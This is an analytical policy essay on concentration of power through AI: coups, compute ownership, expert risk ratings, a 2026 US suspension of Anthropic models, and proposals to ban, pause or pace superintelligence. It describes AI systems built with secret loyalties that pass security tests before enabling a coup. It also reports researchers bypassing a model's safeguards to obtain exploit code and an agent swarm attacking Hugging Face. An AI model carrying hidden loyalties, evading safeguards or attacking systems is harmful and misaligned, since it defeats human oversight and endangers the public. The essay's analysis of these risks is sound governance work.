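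Customers look harder to do without than soldiers, since a company cannot earn much from people with no income. But companies can sell to governments and to one another, so an economy could keep growing while most households mattered less and less to it. Economists have not settled how far this could go.

One can also accept the first three steps but doubt the conclusion, because laws and habits may outlast the bargaining power that produced them. Governments that rely on oil revenue need less from their taxpayers, and many of them are autocratic. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The comparison suggests checks on power are in less danger where institutions are already strong, though oil states, unlike a fully automated state, still need officials and soldiers.

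Competition policy alone cannot resolve this problem. If ten companies sell AI that replaces clerks, the clerks lose as much bargaining power as if one company did, and they may lose it faster because competition makes the AI cheaper. The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished ideological, economic, military and political power. Competition law deals with part of the economic kind. It can stop a company from overcharging an army for drones, but it does not determine who commands the drones.

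### Coups with the help of AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, applied this reasoning to seizing a state in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that once AI is more broadly capable than people, a very small group or even one person could stage a coup, including in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen.

AI could help one person or a small group seize power in three ways. First, a head of government or a military commander could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal to that person instead of to the law. This can happen in the open, since each replacement may look like a sensible saving. Second, somebody inside an AI project could build in a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test and then, after the army has deployed them, carry out a coup for the person who corrupted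 them. Third, a few senior people in a company or government could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and use it to gain power until they can take full control.

Under the safeguards proposed in response, developers should set and enforce rules against such misuse, check their models for hidden loyalties and share access to their best systems with several other parties. Governments should set principles for their own use of AI, oversee frontier projects more closely and buy the AI for critical functions from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers would help because it is harder to corrupt 40 posts at once if they run on four unrelated models instead of one.

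No coup of this kind has taken place, so the argument relies on scenarios, all of which assume much more capable AI. A coup using openly loyal AI systems seems the easiest to prevent, because a legislature can see which posts a government is automating and object before the change is complete. Secret loyalties are harder to deal with because the people best able to find them work for the developer, and may report to the person responsible.

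The risks of a coup and of rogue AI call for some of the same precautions. A test that could detect a model's hidden loyalty to a chief executive might also detect a goal that the model had acquired by accident in training. The two risks could also combine. Someone who uses AI to seize a state has to trust the AI to do the work, and has removed many of the people who might have noticed it misbehaving.

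### Why domestic checks do not protect foreigners

A constitution mainly protects the people who live under it. If an American government misused a large lead in AI, Americans could sue it, go on strike or vote it out, as long as those checks still worked. Danes and Kenyans could not vote in American elections and would find it hard to challenge the government in American courts. Forethought's safeguards might all succeed in preventing a coup in Washington, and a lawfully elected government could still use the same AI systems to dominate other countries with its voters' approval.

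Foreigners have been protected in a different way, because powerful countries needed them as suppliers, buyers and allies. AI could weaken this protection too. If AI did the programming and call-centre work that rich countries now buy from India and the Philippines, those two countries would lose bargaining power as well as income.

A sceptic can point out that the world has survived great inequality between states. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to conquer the Soviet Union. But conquest would also have required millions of soldiers to occupy the country, and those soldiers had families who could vote. Anyone who thinks AI would be different has to show that it could occupy and govern a country, not only destroy it, and nobody has shown this yet.

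Agreements between states also suit some of the four situations better than others. Governments regularly negotiate over access to technology, but they almost never let foreigners inspect the arrangements that limit their own leaders' power. A treaty against AI-enabled coups would therefore be much harder to write than one about sharing access.

### Who has the compute and the models

Published figures on the distribution of AI differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, has measured where clusters (large groups of AI chips that work together) are located and, separately, who owns the chips. Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026) counts chips and data centres. A dashboard by Dror Poleg draws on Epoch's database to compare the computing power used to train notable models.

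| What the figure counts | Result | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of clusters, by location | United States about 75%, China 15% | May 2025 | Epoch AI |
| AI compute, by owner | Five American companies 71% | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| AI compute, by chip supplier | Nvidia over 60% | 2026 report | Stanford HAI |
| Data centres, by location | 5,427 in the United States, over ten times any other country's total | 2026 report | Stanford HAI |
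| Training compute of notable models, by country | United States and China nearly all | August 2026 | Poleg |

The split of 75 and 15 per cent appears in many places, including the estimates that the UN panel gathered. *Estimated AI computing power, by country* (2026), a chart by the bank MUFG, labels the same numbers 2025–26, gives the European Union less than 5 per cent and cites Epoch and the Federal Reserve as sources. These sources are probably all repeating one measurement from the spring of 2025, not reporting separate measurements that agree. The age of that measurement matters because, according to Stanford HAI, the industry's capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

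Epoch's cluster data are also only a sample, covering about 10 to 20 per cent of global cluster performance according to the anonymous dashboard *US vs China*. If Chinese clusters were half as likely as others to get into the data, the true split would be about 65 per cent American and 26 per cent Chinese. The American lead would still be large, but China would look like a much closer rival. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a newer database, updated in November 2026, that uses customs and production records to estimate where chips are located. This method should be better because it does not depend on finding each cluster.

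The 71 per cent in the table is the share of AI compute that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own, wherever the machines are, and its closeness to 75 is a coincidence. According to Epoch AI, that share was 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Ownership is also different from use. Epoch AI found that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, though their share could become much larger within a few years.

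TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* gives a total for US computing power that is not comparable with the other published figures. It puts the total at the equivalent of 39.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the yardstick, while Stanford's total for the whole world is 17.1 million. TRG worked from Epoch's list of clusters, which records each cluster's status, so it may have counted planned machines as well as working ones.

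Counts of models can make the field look less concentrated than it is. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) includes every system trained with more than 10^23 operations. That is a hundredth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, and training at that scale can cost as little as a few hundred thousand dollars. A country can have several such systems but none near the frontier. Training compute is a better guide to the frontier, and almost all of it is in two countries.

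Dependence on a foreign manufacturer limits the American lead. The United States has most of the data centres, but Stanford HAI notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

### How experts rate the risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. Of the experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which were held between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew well, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was in the next five years.

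Power centralisation ranked fourth for average severity, at 3.47 out of 5, only 0.02 behind the three risks tied for first. On average, the experts gave it an 18 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and organisations carried on as they were, and 11 per cent with pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures. Their estimate for competition between developers and states fell much further, from 16.6 per cent to 7 per cent. One panellist called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because those who develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. Saeri and colleagues think this sort of problem calls for competition policy, labour protections and changes in governance, and that technical safeguards inside a model cannot solve it.

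All the experts, whatever their specialism, also chose the three risks that worried them most. Power centralisation was chosen by 23.5 per cent, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent.

The 18 per cent covers more than the chance of an AI dictatorship. The category's full name is "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", so it includes inequality too. A catastrophe could mean authoritarian rule that nobody can remove, more than a million deaths, or a loss of more than $100 billion. Someone who expected AI monopolies to cost the world more than $100 billion over five years could give a high number without expecting a coup.

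The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts are not proven forecasters, that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than good generalist forecasters do. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and 79 per cent of the panel came from Europe or North America, which is a real weakness for a question about who gets left out. The experts' ranking, which puts this risk in the same class as weapons and cyberattacks, deserves more trust than the percentage.

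### The suspension of June 2026

A US government order in June 2026 was the first serious test of the idea of a national lead. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June, the government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

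Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the suspension at two weeks, while The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* puts it at roughly three. The controls were in force for 18 days, until 30 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a licence. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter and also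 gives 18 days. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July.

According to Anthropic, the government did not explain its security concern in any detail in its letter of 12 June. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and promised the government earlier access to future models. Anthropic is an interested party, and the government has not published its evidence.

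The episode fits the idea of a national lead, because one government removed a leading model from users all over the world within hours. Foreign users had no vote, hearing or warning, and they could not bargain with the Commerce Department as an American company could. Americans lost the model too, but some American organisations got Mythos 5 back after the government approved this on 26 June. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating over its international partners. The episode was not a case of one firm dominating a market, since customers could turn to other models. Nobody seized a state, and no AI system gained any power.

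Little lasting harm seems to have followed. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among companies that had hoped to use the models to fix software. Fable 5 had been out for three days, so hardly anyone depended on it yet. A similar order would be far more serious if hospitals and banks had built their work around a model for years, and that prospect has already prompted other countries to consider alternatives.

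The order can also support the case for state power over AI. A government that believes a model is dangerous ought to be able to stop it, and Anthropic says it supports such a power under a transparent legal process. But there was no outside check on whether the government's belief was correct. The order was also not an isolated use of influence, since DW reported that OpenAI had received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

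### Whether fewer hands might be safer

Some people who worry about AI catastrophes would rather see fewer frontier developers. A regulator with 50 specialists can put ten in each of five companies, but only one in each of 50. Fewer developers may also find it easier to slow down together. The June order took effect within hours because one company held the models on computers it could control.

This is a good argument about the number of developers, but the number of people who control them is a separate matter. A single laboratory could answer to one person, or it could answer to a legislature, a court, outside auditors and several governments. The possibility of such broad oversight is part of the appeal of joint development projects. Those who favour fewer developers therefore have to show that the supervisors would be independent of the companies and of any leader who might want the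 systems for themselves. If there are to be more developers, advocates need to explain how they would avoid a race that makes everyone careless.

Wide access to advanced AI would also arm criminals and terrorists. The Delphi panel put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 21 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for power centralisation. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the study does not justify accepting more of one risk to reduce the other.

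Anthropic tries to avoid the choice between restricted and wider access by offering two versions of one model. The public gets most of the abilities, and a short list of partners gets the dangerous ones for defence. This can reduce misuse, but someone has to decide who is on the list, and in June the company and the US government decided together. Supporters of restricted access need to show that wider access would help attackers more than defenders, and that outsiders could challenge the list. Opponents need to show that defenders can repair weaknesses faster than attackers with the same tools can find them.

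A different objection is that the lead may not last. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and no government can switch it off. The gap in quality between the best American and Chinese models has also narrowed, from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in early 2023 to 2.7 points in early 2026, according to figures from Stanford's AI Index that *US vs China* cites. The American lead is this small even though American private investment in AI in 2025 was 23 times China's, at $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion, although those figures leave out Chinese state spending.

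The gap is measured on a public leaderboard, which is a poor guide to the hacking and planning abilities that would matter in a conflict. Kimi K2.7's success with the Amazon test is also little evidence about the frontier, because every model that Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could demonstrate how to exploit the one vulnerability. AI power also depends on compute as well as model quality. If two countries have equally good models and one has five times the compute, it can run about five times as many copies. Anyone who expects open models to eliminate the lead therefore has to show that followers can get the chips as well as the weights. But the lead has shrunk a great deal despite the difference in spending, which anyone who expects it to last has to explain.

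Open models would do more to counter one country's lead in AI than to prevent the loss of checks on power within a country. A clerk replaced by AI loses just as much bargaining power if the model is free as if it is expensive.

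## Banning, pausing or pacing the development of superintelligence

If nobody built superintelligence, nobody could lose control of it or use it to dominate everyone else. Some campaigners therefore want states to agree not to build it, at least for now. Others would ban only a few dangerous capabilities or uses, or slow development without stopping it.

### Four kinds of limit

| Limit | What it forbids | When it applies | What ends it |
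|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Building superintelligence | From the day the agreement takes effect | Nothing, unless the parties change the agreement |
| Pause | Any development beyond a set level | From an agreed date, or after a warning sign | A date, or proof that certain conditions hold |
| Red lines | Particular capabilities or uses | When a developer or government reaches the line | Usually nothing |
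| Pacing | Developing AI faster than an agreed speed | When progress outruns safety work | Safety work catching up |

Proposals that sound like permanent bans on superintelligence can really be pauses. The Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal of October 2025, calls for a "prohibition" that would end once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public strongly supported it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty that would also end when certain conditions held, though it could last for decades.

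A pause can last for a set time or until certain conditions are met. An open letter in 2023 asked developers to stop training the most powerful models for at least six months. When a pause like that runs out, work resumes unless somebody makes the case for an extension, whereas a conditional pause continues until somebody proves that it is safe to resume.

Proposals can also set different limits on the same activity. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) asks every country to stop developing it, which would make it a red line. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes speed limits that would prevent only "full" recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which already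 uses its AI to build better AI systems.

A red line on how AI is used is easier to keep than one on what it can do. A government can decide not to let AI launch nuclear weapons. But a developer may not find out that a model can design a virus until after training it, when the model has already crossed the line.

### The public appeals of 2025

Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Bengio, as well as Hinton and several other Nobel laureates. They asked governments to agree on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its examples included AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and systems that copy themselves without permission, but it left the choice of red lines to governments.

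That was tactically sensible, because a government can support the idea of red lines before it knows which ones it will have to accept. But the hard part of the negotiation is still to come. In September 2026, as Aguirre notes, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must remain in control of AI. Turning that principle into a red line that an inspector could check would take much more work.

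The Statement on Superintelligence followed a month after the red-lines call. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Bengio and Hinton, former US national security adviser Susan Rice, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Rice and Bannon rarely support the same political appeal, but signing a single sentence commits people to little, and the signatories might well disagree about whether to allow Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

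The Statement requires public support as well as safety, so even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe, the prohibition would stay in place until people wanted the technology. This responds to worries about concentration of power as well as loss of control, though the signatories did not specify how to measure public support, or in which countries.

### What the draft treaty would forbid

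Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They published their draft in November 2025 to illustrate what a prohibition could look like. They concede that the political will for it does not exist, and suggest starting with smaller steps that build confidence.

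Under Article I, each state would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to prevent anyone on its territory from doing so. It would also have to stop activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, because nobody knows where the point of no return is. Article II defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

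No inspector could apply that definition to a model that does not exist yet. Article IV therefore limits the amount of computation that developers may use in training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free of oversight |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The developer must report it in advance, use only approved methods, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
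| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The limit of 10^24 is a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. People could go on using these models, partly because developers have published the weights of many of them and nobody can take them back. The lower limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from making an old model much more capable.

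The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have. It required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

Under Article V, states would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility open to inspection. They would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Companies could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. Inspectors would need a way to tell permitted uses from secret training.

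The figure of 16 H100s is consistent with the limits on training. On the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A hobbyist is unlikely to break the rules by accident, and breaking them deliberately with a small cluster would take a long time.

### Why the draft also restricts research

Limits on computation are useful only if the capability achievable with a given amount of it does not grow much each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds every year. If that continued for four years, 16 chips could do in nine days what now takes them two years. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually for home computers.

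Article VIII therefore restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, training methods that spread the work over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. States would have to stop the prohibited part of this research and monitor the rest. They could not fund, publish or teach prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

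The draft's research ban is its most troubling part, because a professor could break the law by giving a lecture. Scher and colleagues accept that banning research is normally a bad idea. They cite as precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private citizen. American courts have never settled whether that law is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing what the magazine said was the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

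The restriction would probably be easier to enforce than it sounds. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Most would change jobs rather than risk prison. But a small team working on an entirely different approach to AI, using ordinary computers, would be much harder to find.

Part of the draft may also be out of date. It allows existing models to keep running because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that these could do little to bring superintelligence closer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. If he is right, a government that signed the draft today would also have to control what existing models do. Scher and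 colleagues warned that such controls would be more invasive and cited this as a reason not to wait.

### Countries outside the treaty, and the nuclear comparison

Members would not normally sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a country that refused to join. Chip sales between members would normally go ahead. Sales of advanced chips that are not for AI would also need authorisation. Countries outside the agreement could still rent computing power in members' data centres, under the same monitoring as everyone else, though Scher and colleagues suggest ending this access too if necessary.

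If a country outside the treaty tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. They could then escalate to other measures to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. The draft calls these Protective Actions and includes a procedure for settling disputes that should make them less common.

Scher and colleagues modelled much of this on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. Both offer states the safe uses of a technology if they give up the dangerous ones and accept inspections. The NPT also provides a possible model for including Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but is recognised as a state by few governments. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty and admits inspectors.

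The draft is stricter than the NPT, which did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from building nuclear weapons. The first three never joined, and North Korea left. The world has survived these four additional nuclear powers, but Scher and colleagues think that it would not survive one superintelligence. Members would therefore have to help with reasonable measures against superintelligence projects anywhere, or at least not obstruct them, whereas the nuclear powers in the NPT promise only not to help other states get nuclear weapons.

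The NPT also let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, whereas the draft would bar even the United States and China from having superintelligence. The two countries would still have a great deal of power over everyone else, because they would be the only initial members of the council that runs the agreement and each could veto its decisions. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written permission from both.

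Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers but argue that the current course is worse. They expect that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a strong argument for anyone who thinks superintelligence is near, but someone who thinks it is decades away would see very little benefit in giving Washington and Beijing joint control over AI research.

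The restrictions would end when the danger had passed. Suggested conditions for this include a field of alignment research with years of success, agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls against misuse. Governments could add others, such as a solution to mass unemployment or concentration of power, and each would give somebody a new reason to keep the restrictions in place.

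### Miotti's case for a ban, and LeCun's jet engines

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 that governments have to prohibit superintelligence everywhere. He writes that people can use a nuclear weapon as a tool, but that a superintelligence would pursue objectives of its own. He says that nobody knows how to keep control of such a system, and that AI capabilities are growing much faster than research on how to control them. Like Bengio, he adds that even if a solution existed, somebody could ignore it.

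Miotti also thinks that governments could enforce the prohibition. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC depends on one Dutch company, ASML, for its machines, and Nvidia designs most of the chips. The largest data centres use as much electricity as small cities, and researchers have followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates with free satellite images. But chips and algorithms are improving, so within a few years developing superintelligence might take too few resources for anyone to notice. He repeated the call in September in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urging governments not to wait for another warning shot.

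Miotti's point about the supply chain is his best, and his historical argument is weaker. He writes that people also doubted nuclear non-proliferation would work, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the states that had nuclear weapons refrained from using them, probably in large part because they feared retaliation. Miotti wants a world in which nobody has superintelligence, and the nuclear treaties have never achieved anything like that for nuclear weapons.

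*Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes LeCun's best-known answer to this kind of worry: "Worrying about superhuman AI alignment today is like worrying turbojet engine safety in 1920". He was talking about safety research, not Miotti's ban, but the comparison works even better against a ban. Nobody in 1920 knew what a turbojet would look like, and the first jet aircraft did not fly until 1939. A 1920 law against jet engines would have prevented no accidents before then and might have stopped useful work on other engines.

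According to the same post, LeCun accepts that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. He also agrees that today's language models are uncontrollable, but he considers them too weak to be a threat. He disagrees with Miotti about how close the danger is and whether current methods lead to it.

If LeCun is right about the methods, a different kind of AI might need far less computation, and the draft treaty's limits on training could hold back language models but miss the systems that turned out to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would not hold up if someone discovered such a method, which is partly why they want to restrict research as well.

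LeCun's comparison with jet engines leaves out how flying became safe. Engineers investigated crashes and corrected the faults, and each crash killed only the people on board or nearby. Those who fear superintelligence think the first serious failure might leave no chance to correct the fault. Also, nobody in 1920 was spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build jets as fast as possible. The comparison is a good argument against detailed safety rules for an unknown machine, but it is less persuasive against a limit on the size of training runs, because that limit can be lifted if he turns out to be right.

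### From "if necessary" to "we must"

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter signed by employees of leading AI companies and published on 28 July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the signatories want to be able to slow down if that becomes necessary. They did not ask for a slowdown now.

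The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, all from people at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By 2 August it had 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Mowshowitz called the letter the most important open letter in years.

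Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) suggests that AI companies might ask for their own industry to be slowed down because they face a prisoner's dilemma. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said after the Hugging Face attack that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare.

Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he writes that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He gives two reasons. One is the growing use of AI to build AI. The other is the Hugging Face attack, after which he fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposes three steps:

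1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

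Amodei says he does not want to stop training. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can now learn a great deal from the models they have, and he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He thus explains how the extra time would be used, which people who want a pause often neglect to do.

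According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for a slowdown, but Trump rejected the idea and Chinese state media attacked it. Musk heavily qualified his support, saying that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could hold back what they had developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Delaying public releases is a different policy from slowing research, and it would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because that happened during an internal test.

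Amodei's plan also gives China little reason to take part. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants any slowdown to preserve the American lead and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The draft treaty, by contrast, offers China a veto and normal access to chips. A Chinese government that was very afraid of AI might still accept Amodei's plan, since slower American development would make China safer too, but it could get much of that benefit without promising anything.

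In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement and a slower pace at the frontier. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts rather than shows that careful work can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race too.

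Amodei has a close view of what the models can do, and he also has a financial interest in a policy that lets Anthropic keep building. His argument about how to use the extra time is good regardless of that interest, but his confidence that a year or two would be enough deserves more suspicion.

### Where superintelligence begins

Nobody can identify the moment when an AI system becomes superintelligent, which is a common objection to a ban. But laws often use a measurable limit in place of a vague danger. Most countries forbid driving above a fixed blood alcohol level, although no driver becomes dangerous at exactly that level. Under the draft treaty, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove that intent.

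The limit on training compute would stop a harmless model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP but might permit a dangerous one trained with half as much compute and a better method. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Their draft lets the head of its technical body tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, though the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it.

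Pacing has a similar problem, because it requires a way to measure the speed of AI development. Governments could limit how fast training runs grow, set a minimum time between new models, or cap the share of research that AI does, but a company could obey any one of these rules and speed up in other ways. A red line such as "no AI may launch a nuclear weapon" is fairly clear, while "no recursive self-improvement" is not, because programmers at every frontier developer already use AI to write code, and that might count.

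### Rewards for cheating

If every honest country stopped, a dishonest one could get ahead, and how far would depend on how much it could do in secret. On the draft's assumptions about chips, training a model with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit, would take about 1,300 H100s for three months, costing some $40 million at 2025 prices. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find, that one with 1,000 might not be, and that sites with fewer than 100 could be very hard to find. A cheater could therefore plausibly exceed the limit tenfold. Exceeding it a hundredfold in the same time would take about 13,000 chips, which somebody would probably notice.

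Training a new model with ten times the permitted computation might not gain a cheater much at first, because everyone could still use existing models that took at least as much. Further training of an existing model looks like a more attractive way to cheat, because the cheater would start from a model that was already good and could exceed the limit on further training tenfold in three months with about 130 chips. If the cheater also kept improving its algorithms in secret, its advantage would grow every year. A ban is therefore fairly resistant to cheating at first but becomes less so over time.

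Miotti argues that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building superintelligence. A government that agrees would have little reason to cheat on the treaty, since cheating would endanger its own people, but one that thinks it could control superintelligence might cheat to get ahead. The treaty therefore needs inspections unless its members are sure that they all share Miotti's view.

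### The cost of delay

Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a ban lasting decades would mean a great many preventable deaths and less economic growth. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposal gives up benefits, but it would let people use existing models and develop specialised medical AI, so the benefits lost would be those that only more advanced general AI could provide.

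The disagreement depends on how many lives advanced AI would save, how likely it is to cause extinction and how much a halt would reduce that risk. Suppose, for illustration, that more advanced AI would save ten million lives a year that existing and specialised AI could not. A ten-year halt would then lead to 100 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so the halt would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. On these assumptions, someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, a figure that Scher and colleagues use repeatedly, should accept the halt if it removed more than an eighth of the risk, while someone who puts it at 1 per cent should reject the halt even if it removed the risk entirely.

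On the same assumptions, a two-year slowdown would result in 20 million deaths, and would need to reduce the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point to offset them. Pacing is the better choice if most of the useful safety work can happen early, while a long halt is better if alignment is so difficult that two years would achieve almost nothing. If future generations are counted, a smaller reduction in risk would justify either policy. But the delay has to make AI safer when it arrives, because merely postponing the same danger saves far fewer people.

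### Enforcement and war

The draft treaty could lead to the use of force, because by its reasoning members cannot tolerate a single exception. Scher and colleagues compare the danger of one superintelligence outside the treaty to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. They also point out that gathering chips into known sites would make them easier to disable. Miotti is more cautious and mentions only export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. These might delay a determined country without stopping it, and Miotti would then have to choose between supporting force and accepting that the plan had failed.

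The nuclear record suggests that states use force mainly against weaker countries. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 although Iraq was a party to the NPT. Nobody attacked North Korea when it left the treaty in 2003 or when it tested a nuclear weapon three years later. Members of an AI treaty might launch cyberattacks or air strikes against a small country outside it, but they would hesitate to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country. The draft's council could not order action against the United States or China, since each has a veto.

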